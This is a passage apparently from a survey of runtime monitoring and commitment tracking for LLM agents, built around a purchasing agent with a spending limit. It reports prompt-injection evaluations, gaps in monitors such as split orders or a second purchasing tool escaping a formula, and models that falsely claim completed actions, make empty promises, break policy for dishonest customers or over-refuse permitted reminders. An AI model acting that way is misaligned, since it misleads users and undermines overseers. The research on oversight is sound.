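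StateGraph also handles dependent beliefs differently, by trying to recover the missing justifications from the conversation. For example, an agent might believe that a user is free on Friday afternoon, conclude that a 3 p.m. review is feasible, and plan to schedule it. If the user then mentions a flight that afternoon, the first belief is false, but the message doesn't directly contradict the second.

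StateGraph looks for pairs of entries that may be connected and asks a language model whether the second would still hold if the first failed. The dependency is strict if it wouldn't, and weak if the answer is uncertain or the second entry has other support. When a belief fails, StateGraph withdraws the beliefs that strictly depend on it, unless they have independent support, and holds back any action that relies on the withdrawn beliefs. Doyle's system works in much the same way, except that in StateGraph a language model supplies the reasons and can get them wrong.

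StateGraph identified the affected beliefs and actions more accurately than Wang and colleagues' version of CUPMEM on 50 cases they wrote. On a score that penalizes both missed items and false alarms, it led by 6.9 points when the effect was one step away and by 26.0 points at three or more steps. This is evidence for tracking dependencies explicitly, though the test is small and they designed it to measure exactly this.

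### Answers that ignore the new belief

If accurate memory doesn't guarantee suitable advice, a monitor also has to check the answer. Most checking methods extract the claims in a draft and compare each one with the evidence. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, show that this misses many outdated beliefs because a draft can rely on a belief without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may consist entirely of places in Seattle without claiming that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and all answers to questions with a false premise, but in only 38% of answers to open requests.

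StateAuditor adds a check in the opposite direction, listing what has changed about the user and testing whether the draft suits each current value. To justify a correction, a model proposes a change, such as from "Seattle" to "Austin", and quotes an old and a new memory entry as evidence. An ordinary program then checks that both quotations appear in memory and that the new one is later. If they pass, a model rewrites the draft.

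StateAuditor scored 73.6% on all 400 STALE scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts. An earlier version with checks in both directions but no proposed changes scored 68.6%, and the unchecked drafts scored 39.5%. Most of the gain over the earlier version came from rejecting premises and acting on changes. For open requests, StateAuditor scored 80.5% on co-referential conflicts and 75.5% on propagated ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with CUPMEM's because the two systems used different models.

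The earlier version reached only 69.2% when given the same extra evidence and computation, so most of the improvement came from proposing explicit changes. The program's check of quotations and dates added almost nothing to accuracy. The check also can't determine whether a later fact replaces an earlier one. In a separate test, it accepted all 290 pairs in which the later fact did not replace the earlier one.

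The full system also rewrote 80% of answers even in tests without any conflict, mostly by adding a question for the user. A version that corrected answers but never added questions rewrote 3% of them and still scored 72.3% on STALE. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, StateAuditor did not improve accuracy.

### Repairing the record and repairing the world

An agent's mistakes can affect the outside world as well as its memory and answers. Suppose the purchasing agent meant to order 4 chairs and ordered 40. Software that shortens or tidies the agent's history might "correct" the recorded order to 4. A monitor that reads only the history would then find no problem, and 40 chairs would still arrive.

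Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effects of such edits on tasks in which an agent fills in a plan, for example by choosing a meal or a venue for each slot in a weekly grid. They stopped the agent at 319 points after it had entered a wrong value, changed its history in one of several ways while leaving the wrong value in the plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished or incorrect entries that model got right.

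| Change to the history | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A note with no useful information | 51% |
| A note naming the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent had already entered the right value | 44% |

The note and the false record both contained the right value, but the note helped and the false record did harm, so seeing the right value wasn't enough. This may be because agents use the history to decide what still needs doing and skip tasks that appear finished. But the note also appeared to come from a different author and left the error visible, so the experiment doesn't show that the note helped only because it was true.

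In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the database itself as well as the record. They stopped an agent just after it had changed the database, then either kept or undid the change and gave the next agent a receipt reporting success or failure. The table shows how often the next agent completed the whole task.

| Receipt | Change missing from database | Change present in database |
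|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, the agents did better with the true receipt. A false report of failure can also cause duplicate actions, such as a purchasing agent placing a second order. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

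Pakhomov and colleagues created these mismatches deliberately, but similar ones occur without intervention. The agents that produced the starting points for the first experiment declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of them, the plan still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered. The tool had saved the value, but its confirmation didn't show that the value was right.

The two kinds of error therefore need different repairs. If b1 is false, correcting the agent's memory is enough to fix that belief, because the belief does not affect the warehouse. An order for 40 chairs has to be changed with the supplier first. Until the supplier confirms the change, the history should keep the original order and a note that it still needs correcting.

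## Turning promises into records that can be checked

A supplier's database records an order for 40 chairs, but the only record of a promise to have them set up by Friday may be a chat message. A monitor can't check that promise until somebody has worked out who owes what to whom, by when, and what would end the obligation.

### Keeping an intention and owing a promise

Agent theory uses "commitment" in two senses. In the first, an agent is committed to its own intentions and doesn't drop them at the first difficulty. Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions are more than a combination of beliefs and desires, partly because they persist in this way. As van Zee, Doder and colleagues explain in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), other plans build on an intention. Reconsidering the intention can therefore mean revising all of those plans, which takes time the agent may not have.

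Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), put this sense into logic. They start from a *persistent goal*, which is a goal that the agent believes it has not yet reached, and which it keeps until it believes either that it has reached it or that it never will. They then define what it means for agent x to intend action a:

INTEND(x, a) := P-GOAL x [DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a]

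In words, *x* has a persistent goal of doing *a* immediately after believing that it is about to do *a*. The belief condition excludes accidents, so an agent that orders chairs through a typing error has not carried out an intention to order them. Van Zee and colleagues report that one textbook calls this approach "the road to hell" because of its complexity, and that later logics treat intention as a basic notion instead of defining it. The definition also omits other reasons for dropping an intention, which a later section covers.

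In the second sense, a commitment is something that one party owes another. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes it as C(x, y, G, p), where the debtor x owes it to the creditor y to make p true, and G is the group whose rules apply to both. Whether p is true is a fact about the world, so a monitor can establish that a language model has broken a promise without first determining what the model believes.

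The supplier's letter shows how the two senses differ. If the agent accepts n and knows of no other shop, it believes that the chairs will not be ready by Friday evening, so its persistent goal ends, but it still owes Dana the chairs.

Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* also distinguishes *practical* commitments, which are commitments to bring something about, from *dialectical* ones, which are commitments to the truth of a claim. Commitments c1 and c2 are practical, whereas the formulas that Salla and colleagues call commitments resemble the dialectical kind.

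### Six fields and a life cycle

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, build on Singh's work and define a commitment with six fields. The debtor owes the creditor an action once a condition holds, within a certain time, unless something releases the debtor. If Dana is the creditor of both promises, the records could look like this:

| Field | c1: spending limit | c2: chairs |
|---|---|---|
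| Debtor | The purchasing agent | The purchasing agent |
| Creditor | Dana | Dana |
| Condition | A purchase would take the day's total above €500, and Dana has not approved it | None |
| Action | Do not place the order | Have the chairs set up |
| Deadline | None; applies every day | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| Release | Dana withdraws the limit | Dana no longer needs the chairs |

Filling in the fields means settling details that the original wording leaves open. "Friday evening" needs a clock time, and 6 p.m. is only one reading. Dana's approval belongs in the condition of c1, not in its release field, because a release would let her approval of one €640 order end the spending limit permanently.

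Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, shows how a commitment develops using the example of a buyer who has promised to pay if the goods arrive. The commitment is conditional at first. When the goods arrive, it becomes *detached*, meaning the buyer now owes the payment unconditionally. Paying satisfies the commitment, even if the buyer pays early. If the goods arrive and the buyer never pays, the buyer has violated the commitment. If the goods never arrive and the buyer never pays, the commitment expires.

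Without a deadline, a monitor can't establish that a buyer has broken a promise to pay, because the buyer may still pay later. A deadline fixes the moment when a missing payment becomes a violation. Singh's 1999 definition of commitments left out time for simplicity.

c2 has no condition, so it is detached from the start, and the monitor can give a final verdict on Friday at 6 p.m. c1 works differently. Each purchase that would exceed the limit triggers it again, and no single event fulfills it once and for all, so the monitor has to check it before every order. The next section expresses the "never" in c1 and the "by" in c2 as temporal formulas.

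The parties can also change or end a commitment. This table applies Singh's operations to c2:

| Operation | Who can perform it | Effect on c2 |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The agent owes Dana the chairs |
| Discharge | The debtor, by meeting the condition | The chairs are ready and c2 ends in success |
| Cancel | The debtor, if the group's rules allow it | c2 ends without the chairs |
| Release | The creditor or the group | c2 ends as neither a success nor a failure |
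| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Another agent now owes Dana the chairs |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorized, or the group | The agent now owes the chairs to a colleague of Dana's |

Cancellation and release both end the commitment early, so a log that records only "c2 closed" doesn't show which one happened. If the agent could cancel whenever it liked, it could avoid every violation by canceling just before the deadline. Singh insists that agents must be able to revoke commitments, but not arbitrarily, and leaves the limits to the group's policies. The monitor therefore needs to record who ended a commitment and which rule allowed it.

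### When a belief undermines an intention

Van Zee and colleagues provide a test for whether an agent's intentions still fit its beliefs. They represent each intention as an action with a time. Suppose that each day is one time step, starting with Wednesday as time 0, and that the agent intends to order the chairs on Wednesday and assemble them on Friday:

I = {(order, 0), (assemble, 2)}

The agent has no plan for Thursday yet. Its intentions pass the test if its beliefs do not rule out the following formula:

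Cohere(I) = ◇₀ ⋁ₓ pre(order, x, assemble)₀

pre(order, x, assemble)₀ means that, starting on Wednesday, the preconditions hold for ordering, then doing x, then assembling. The symbol ⋁ₓ means that this is true for at least one action x the agent could take on Thursday, including doing nothing. The symbol ◇₀ means "it is possible, as of Wednesday, that". Beliefs and intentions are *coherent* if the agent's beliefs do not imply that Cohere(I) is false.

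This is a weak requirement, because the agent only has to avoid believing that the preconditions can't hold. It doesn't have to believe that they do. Van Zee and colleagues give the example of a traveler who intends to take the train to Paris. The traveler may plan the trip without knowing whether any tickets are left, but not while believing they are sold out. Similarly, the purchasing agent's intentions are coherent even if it hasn't found anyone to assemble the chairs.

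Before the letter, doing nothing on Thursday is enough, because the chairs arrive on Friday anyway. Once the agent accepts n, doing nothing is no longer enough. If there is no other shop, no action on Thursday can get the chairs to the office by Friday, so the agent's intentions are incoherent.

If a second shop can deliver by Friday for €640, the intentions remain coherent, but only because x can be "buy from the second shop". If the agent makes that purchase in every possible course of events in which it assembles the chairs on Friday, the logic implies that it will make the purchase, even though it never decided to. Without Dana's approval, the purchase would break c1. Van Zee and colleagues describe the same problem with a household robot that can afford either groceries or cleaning equipment. The robot intends to buy both, and the logic implies that it will rob a bank in between.

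They suggest giving the robot the belief that it will not rob a bank in any possible future. For the purchasing agent, this would mean writing c1 as a belief that it will never make an unapproved purchase above the limit. But beliefs can change, so if the agent must never take an action, they recommend removing it from the agent's options. The harness could do this by refusing any order that breaks c1.

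#### Revising beliefs first

When new information arrives, van Zee and colleagues have the agent revise its beliefs by the AGM rules before it considers its intentions. This order prevents wishful thinking, since the agent can't reject the supplier's letter just because it wants the chairs on Friday. The second step must satisfy five postulates. The right-hand column covers the case where there is no second shop.

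| Postulate | Requirement | With the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The resulting intentions are coherent with the agent's beliefs. | The agent drops the Friday assembly. |
| P2 | The agent adopts a new intention if it is coherent by itself, even at the expense of old ones. | If the planner proposes Monday, the agent adopts it. |
| P3 | If the new intention is coherent with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all. | If the letter had only confirmed Friday, both intentions would have stayed. |
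| P4 | The agent adds nothing except the new intention. | The agent does not move the assembly to Monday unless the planner proposes it. |
| P5 | The agent drops no more than it has to. | The agent keeps the order. |

It also matters whether the agent handles a new belief and a new intention together. In another example, an agent plans to see the dentist and then eat out. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it also decides to go to the movies at the time it would have eaten. If it considers both changes at once, P5 makes it keep the dentist and add the movie. If it considers the new belief first, it may drop the dentist to keep the meal, then drop the meal for the movie, and so miss the dentist for no reason. The purchasing agent should therefore draft a new plan before it decides which intentions to drop.

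Separating beliefs about the world from beliefs that depend on plans also solves an old problem with truth maintenance systems (TMSs). The agent plans to hire an assembler because the chairs would otherwise be in boxes on Friday. Once it adds the plan, it believes that the chairs will be assembled. A TMS that treats this like any other belief removes the reason for the plan, and then the plan itself, so the agent expects boxed chairs again and makes the same plan again. Van Zee and colleagues avoid this cycle by having the planner read only *strong* beliefs, which do not depend on the agent's intentions. *Weak* beliefs, such as "the chairs will be assembled", also take those intentions into account.

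Their postulates cover only the first sense of commitment. After the agent drops the Friday assembly, its beliefs and intentions are coherent again, but the record of c2 is still open. The monitor will have to report a violation at 6 p.m. on Friday unless Dana releases the agent, Dana agrees to a later date, or the agent validly cancels.

### Promises that are empty from the start

The letter made c2 unattainable after the agent had promised it. Some promises are impossible from the moment the agent makes them. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes may say, "I will remind you tomorrow", but it will not be running tomorrow unless the user writes again. Tang and colleagues call this an *empty commitment*. A monitor can detect it from a single reply and a description of the agent's tools and runtime, the conditions under which the agent runs. Their checker has three main steps:

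1. **Find the promises.** A language model reads the user's message and the agent's whole turn, including tool calls. It extracts every promise of later action and notes who is to act, when, and what this would require. It ignores suggestions, statements of ability and text that the agent drafts for the user, such as an email. It doesn't see which tools the agent has, so they can't influence what it counts as a promise.
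2. **Decide whether the agent can keep them.** Fixed rules compare each promise with the agent's tools and with whether it can act later, schedule actions, remember past conversations and assign work to people. A language model decides only the cases that the rules don't cover or where the first step was uncertain.
3. **Look for the tool call.** If a tool could carry out the promise, the checker looks for a call to that tool in the same turn. A promise with the call is *anchored*, and one without it is *unanchored*.

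An empty commitment can fail in three ways:

| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Nothing available to the agent can perform the action | "I'll email you the receipt," from an agent that can't send email |
| Temporal | The agent won't be running at the right time and can't schedule anything | "I'll check the delivery on Thursday" |
| Agentive | Someone else has to act, and the agent can't assign them the task | "A colleague will assemble the chairs" |

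In a further step, a language model answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it declines the request or claims to have completed an action that no tool performed. An ordinary program then gives each reply one of eight labels. Three count as failures: an empty commitment, an unanchored promise and a false claim of completion, such as "Reminder set" when no reminder exists. A separate label, *over-refusal*, marks replies that decline something the agent could have done.

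The checker doesn't compare the details of the tool call with the promise, so it passes a reminder set for the wrong day. It also doesn't check the state of the world. If the purchasing agent uses a tool to book assemblers, the checker passes "The chairs will be set up by Friday evening" both before and after the supplier's letter. Catching that problem requires a coherence test like the one above. The checker looks only for promises to do something, so it misses promises to refrain, like c1. A later section covers promises that an agent could keep but breaks.

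### How often models make empty promises

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". They tested models on these requests in five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory or a way to create tickets for human staff. Each setup had two versions, only one of which described the runtime. The models also played two roles, a general assistant and a customer-support agent.

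Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters produced 23,440 replies. These are their average failure rates as general assistants:

| Setup | Runtime not described | Runtime described |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 25.0% |
| Basic tools | 32.8% | 19.5% |
| Basic tools and scheduler | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Basic tools and memory | 28.8% | 22.6% |
| Basic tools and tickets | 23.7% | 15.4% |

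The 45.9% consists of 37.2% empty commitments and 8.7% false claims of completion. Adding a tool mainly removed the failures that tool addressed. A scheduler, for example, almost eliminated temporal failures, but the models still promised to send emails.

Tang and colleagues separately tested a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. With no tools and no description of the runtime, it failed in 4.4% of replies. In 81.6%, it said it couldn't do what the user asked or explained how the user could do it. With a scheduler, 1.2% of its promises that needed a tool call lacked one, compared with 7.6% for the smaller models. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked for missing details, such as a time.

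GPT-6.1 Sol judged every model's replies, including its own. People checked replies only from the four smaller models, so the 4.4% was not checked against human labels. GPT-6.1 Sol also ran with different settings from the other models. The gap is large enough that a real difference seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

#### How far to trust the checker

Two people labeled 300 replies, including 100 that both of them labeled. Their chance-corrected agreement on the outcome was 0.94 out of 1. The checker's agreement with them was 0.70, and it chose the same label in 77% of cases. It flagged 92% of the replies that people had labeled as failures, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by the human labels. Its most common error was marking an honest refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise.

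Tang and colleagues estimate that the failure rate without tools is still at least 31.5% after removing these false alarms. This is about 69% of 45.9%, so the estimate assumes that false alarms are as common in this setup as in the whole sample.

The failure rate also depends on the mix of requests. Across both roles, the models failed on 82% of requests to remember something for next time, but on 19% of requests to monitor something. More than half of the requests came from handwritten templates, because real chat logs contained almost no suitable ones. The failure rate was 26.2% on requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands.

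False alarms were much more common in ordinary conversation. Tang and colleagues sampled nearly 50,000 exchanges from 2023 and 2024, when the chatbots had no tools. They ran the checker on about 8,600 of them, which included every reply worded like a promise or a claim of completion and a random selection of the rest. People reviewed 49 of its reports of empty promises and confirmed only seven. Most of the others were part of a story or email that the user had asked for, or described what the chatbot was about to do in the same reply. A purchasing agent that drafts letters to suppliers could trigger the same kind of false alarm.

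### Three ways to prevent them

Tang and colleagues tested three fixes on the smaller models. The first adds a description of the runtime to the agent's instructions, as in the table above. The second, a *capability card*, adds rules such as never promising a later action without scheduling it. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the same model rewrite those that fail. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

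| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Over-refusal can't occur without tools, because the agent can't fulfill any of the requests. With a scheduler, the rate was 6.9% before any fix, and the capability card more than doubled it. The models declined to set reminders they could have set. Rewriting caused less over-refusal with a scheduler, but increased it by 5.0 points with a memory.

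Rewriting has an advantage in this comparison because the same checker selects the replies to rewrite and scores the results. The solver-based repairs of Salla and colleagues likewise improve the measure that triggers them. Rewriting also changes only the text of the reply, not the tool calls. If the purchasing agent promises Dana a reminder without creating one, rewriting removes the promise, but Dana still won't get a reminder.

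## Checking actions against commitments while the agent runs

Once c1 and c2 are on record, a monitor can compare them with what the agent does. The standard method is runtime verification. Somebody writes the commitment as a formula about the trace, and a program turns the formula into a small state machine. Each new event moves the machine to its next state, which determines whether the verdict is satisfied, violated or undecided.

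The machine for c2 starts in a waiting state, where the verdict is undecided. If the chairs are set up, it moves to "satisfied". If Friday 6 p.m. comes first, it moves to "violated". Other events, such as emails and price checks, do not change its state.

### Formulas that look back

Many commitments depend on what happened earlier, so their formulas need temporal operators. Here p and q are statements that can be true or false at each event.

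| Operator | Symbol | True now if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously | ● p | p was true at the event just before this one | The agent's last step was a price check |
| Once | ◆ p | p is true now or was true at some earlier event | Dana has approved this order |
| Since | p S q | q was true at some point, and p has been true at every event after it | Nobody has withdrawn the approval since Dana gave it |
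| Once, within a time limit | ◆[0,24] p | p was true at some point in the last 24 hours | Dana's approval is at most a day old |

Two more operators refer to future events. □ p means that p is true at every event, and F p means that p will eventually be true.

The monitor doesn't have to reread the trace to evaluate "since". It can work out the current value from the previous one:

p S q = q ∨ (p ∧ ●(p S q))

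If the formula has a time limit, the monitor also has to store one number. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013), which applies the method to the Android operating system, uses the shortest time limit under which the formula was true at the previous event. Suppose Dana approves an order at 9:00 on Wednesday and her approval is good for 24 hours. At the next event, at 15:00, the monitor stores 6. If the following event comes at 10:00 on Thursday, the monitor adds the 19 hours since then and gets 25, so the approval has expired.

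### Two orders of €320

For c1, let o be an order and let total be the day's spending including o. The formula is:

□ ((order(o) ∧ total > 500) → ◆ approved(o))

In words, whenever an order takes the day's total above €500, Dana must already have approved that order. Suppose the agent buys chairs in two batches without asking her:

| Wednesday | Event | Is this order within €500? | Day's total | Verdict on c1 |
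|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | First order, €320 | Yes | €320 | No violation |
| 14:30 | Second order, €320 | Yes | €640 | Violated |

A monitor that checked each call separately would allow both orders, so the monitor has to keep a running total of spending. Barke and Murali list staying within a budget as one of the rules that need a logic with counting or arithmetic.

The monitor can keep the running total in a separate counter and pass the state machine only a true-or-false value for whether the total is above 500. Otherwise, the state machine would need a different state for every possible total.

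### A verdict that has to wait

A verdict is final only if nothing that happens later could change it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, therefore use four values. A formula can be permanently satisfied or permanently violated, and if neither is settled yet, it is either satisfied so far or unsatisfied so far. If the agent places only the first €320 order, the verdicts develop like this:

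| Time | Event | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 10:05 | The agent orders chairs for €320 | Satisfied so far | Unsatisfied so far |
| Wednesday afternoon | The supplier's letter arrives | Satisfied so far | Unsatisfied so far |
| Friday, 5 p.m. | There are still no chairs | Satisfied so far | Unsatisfied so far |
| Friday, 6 p.m. | The deadline passes | Satisfied so far | Permanently violated |

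c1 can't become permanently satisfied while the spending limit applies. The letter doesn't change the verdict on c2, because the formula mentions only the chairs and the deadline, and on paper the agent could still set them up in time. Warning Dana on Wednesday requires the agent's beliefs as well, which a later section adds.

The monitor also needs to run on a timer. If it runs only when the agent calls a tool, and the agent does nothing on Friday evening, the monitor won't detect the missed deadline until the next call.

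### Testing a call before it runs

AGENT-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, checks each tool call before the harness runs it. Developers write rules with five predicates:

| Predicate | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Whenever the agent calls one tool, it has already called another | Look up the price before ordering |
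| After | Whenever the agent calls one tool, it later calls another | Notify Dana after ordering |
| Seq | The agent calls two tools in this order at some point | Compare suppliers, then order |
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition | Never order from a blocked supplier |
| Exists | At least one call to a tool meets a condition | Order chairs at least once |

Rules can set conditions on a call's arguments, and some can also refer to the results of earlier calls or to data that the tools hold. For example, one rule for a shop's service agent requires the agent to look up a customer before it opens an order, and that customer must own the order. None of the five predicates adds up amounts, so for c1 a developer would have to supply a function that reads the day's total from the purchasing system.

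When the model proposes a call, AGENT-C proceeds as follows:

1. It adds the call to the end of the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic.
2. A solver, Z3, checks whether the two are satisfiable together. They are if the trace has at least one possible continuation that follows every rule.
3. If so, the harness runs the call. Otherwise, AGENT-C discards it and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

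"Possible" here means logically possible. A rule that the agent must assemble the chairs after ordering them remains satisfiable after the supplier's letter, because the solver has no information about deliveries. If the model tries to finish before meeting such a requirement, AGENT-C ends the run with an error.

With open-weight models, AGENT-C can delete just the rejected call and continue generating from there, but with commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt. Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks with the first method and 37% with the second.

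Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which another language model plays a customer. They compared it with an agent without safeguards and with two other systems, DynaGuard and AgentSpec. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge calls against the written policy, and AgentSpec uses rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and the second is the percentage in which it both followed the policy and completed the task.

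| Agent | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no safeguards | 38 / 26 | 35 / 17 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77 / 10 | 69 / 17 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84 / 37 | 79 / 39 |
| Qwen3-32B, AGENT-C | 100 / 53 | 100 / 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no safeguards | 93 / 77 | 70 / 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AGENT-C | 100 / 80 | 100 / 44 |
| GPT-5, no safeguards | 92 / 71 | 71 / 38 |
| GPT-5, AGENT-C | 100 / 74 | 100 / 43 |

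The perfect scores follow from the design, since the solver rejects every call that breaks a rule. The completion figures are more informative, but they also favor AGENT-C, because a task completed by breaking the policy counts as a failure. AgentSpec still scored slightly higher than AGENT-C on completion in the airline tasks. In 17 further retail tasks with a dishonest customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of runs without safeguards and in none with AGENT-C.

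AGENT-C's checks and retries take time. Qwen3-32B needed 480 seconds per ordinary task on average, compared with 333 without safeguards.

### Contracts with an assumption and a guarantee

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, represents each rule as a contract. The *guarantee* is what the agent must do, and the *assumption* is what its environment must provide for the guarantee to apply. For c1, the assumption could be that the shop returns a price for every order. If the shop doesn't return one, the monitor reports a failure of the environment rather than the agent.

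Both parts are formulas in linear temporal logic on finite traces, which has the operators "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". The formulas combine simple tests that a program can run on each event, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or how often it has done so. Tests can also use running totals, but the only one in the published list counts tokens, so c1 would need a new counter for euros.

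ContrAgent checks each proposed call against every contract, including the effect the call would have on the counters. If the call would permanently violate a contract, ContrAgent can block it, replace it with a safer call or refer it to a person. It also removes the refused call from the trace. Otherwise the refused €320 order would still count toward the day's total, and the agent couldn't buy even a €20 cable afterwards.

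Before the agent starts, ContrAgent also tests whether all the contracts can be satisfied at once and lists the smallest groups that conflict. This test would miss the conflict between c1 and c2 because it depends on the agent's beliefs.

The main live test ran a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. Its rules permit some tasks and forbid others.

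| Method | Completed permitted tasks | Blocked forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The two methods that rely on a language model to apply the rules were also much more likely to refuse permitted tasks. With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. But the weaker agent completed 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%.

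These results may not hold for rules originally written in ordinary prose, because SOPBench supplies its rules in a structured form. The contracts also did worse on recorded runs from 23 models, catching only 75% of the unsafe runs, and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work.

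### Four classes of policy

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much such formulas can detect. They used metric first-order temporal logic, which has the backward-looking operators above and can also refer to individual people, orders and amounts. An existing program, MonPoly, checked the formulas against recorded agent runs, some ordinary and some in which planted instructions had misled the agent.

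They divide policies into four classes:

| Class | Example for the purchasing agent | Harmful runs flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | Flag every payment, email or deletion | 70% | 29% |
| Relation to earlier data | Flag payments to anyone not in earlier account records | 70% | 24% |
| Timing | Flag orders if Dana's approval is over 24 hours old | Not measurable | Not measurable |
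| Meaning of free text | Flag emails that mislead Dana about the delivery | Outside the method | Outside the method |

The first two rows come from different sets of runs, so the fair comparison for the second row is a rule that flags every payment in that row's runs. That rule flagged 79% of the harmful runs and 44% of the ordinary ones. Checking the recipient against earlier records removed nearly half of the false alarms but missed a few more attacks. This comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, but the pattern held across many models. Of 700 ordinary runs, the recipient check cleared 75 that the simpler rule had flagged.

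The rules in the first row were also supposed to use history, by requiring an earlier approval for each risky action. But the recordings contained almost no approvals, so the rules flagged nearly every risky action. In many of the runs, the user gave one instruction at the start and had no chance to approve anything later. Kekatos and colleagues also examined a collection in which users could reply, where 52.5% of the runs included permission before the agent changed anything.

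They couldn't test timing rules on the recordings because none had timestamps. On short logs they wrote themselves, MonPoly gave the right verdicts, for example allowing an action 12 hours after consent and flagging it after 48. This confirms that the logic can express such rules but doesn't show how many real violations the rules would catch.

The method can't check free text because a formula can only test recorded fields, such as the tool, the recipient and the time. Suppose the agent has read the supplier's letter and still emails Dana that the chairs will come on Friday. The email passes every rule because the tool is permitted and the recipient is known. In one collection, about 29% of the cases were harmful only because of the content of a text. In another collection, where most of the unsafe cases were of this kind, the general rules flagged 24% of the unsafe runs and 16% of the safe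 ones.

A language model can judge the text and pass its answer to the monitor as another field, but the monitor's verdict is then only as reliable as the model's judgment. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) combines a text check with separate checks of time and place. Each check can return an uncertain verdict, and an uncertain verdict from the text check can't produce a definite refusal.

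### Observing, warning and blocking

A monitor can apply the same formula after a run, during it or before each action. The safest way to use a doubtful rule is to record violations without blocking them, because a mistake then doesn't stop the agent's work. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 recorded customer-service runs against 37 policy rules. Depending on the field, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, but for every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Nearly all of this came from one rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the model broke in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. With that rule excluded, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks in all four attempts with no violation. A monitor that blocked every violation would have interrupted almost all of the successful runs over a procedural rule.

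In the runs that Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues studied, the general rules gave a warning before the harmful call in 52% of successful attacks. In another 18% they flagged only the harmful call itself, and in 30% they flagged nothing. The early warnings typically came one tool call ahead, which gives a program enough time to stop the agent but rarely gives a person enough time to read the warning and respond.

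Blocking a call prevents a violation if the monitor can test the call first. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues run each proposed call on a copy of the system's state and apply it to the real state only if the result breaks no rule. In their simulation of medical evacuations, an agent that ignored the policy broke it in most missions without this check and in none with it. After a refusal, the agent still reached a permitted outcome about 80% of the time. Refusals can also end a task, as in SOPBench's healthcare tasks, where some agents didn't try again.

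Blocking works for c1 because c1 only forbids something. It can't make the agent keep c2, which requires chairs to be assembled. ContrAgent reminds the agent of duties like this and records a violation if one is still open when the session ends.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues recommend using their general rules, which have a false-alarm rate of 29%, to select runs for human review rather than for blocking. The running total for c1 is exact, so blocking is reasonable there if the formula is right.

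### When the formula misstates the promise

Like a solver, a monitor can't tell whether a formula means what Dana meant. Each of these versions of c1 gets it wrong:

| What the formula for c1 requires | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Each order is at most €500 | Both €320 orders pass |
| Orders in the last 24 hours total at most €500 | An order on Wednesday evening blocks one on Thursday morning |
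| Above €500, Dana has once approved *an* order | A single approval lifts the limit permanently |
| Calls to "place_order" total at most €500 a day | Purchases through a second tool, "buy_now", don't count |

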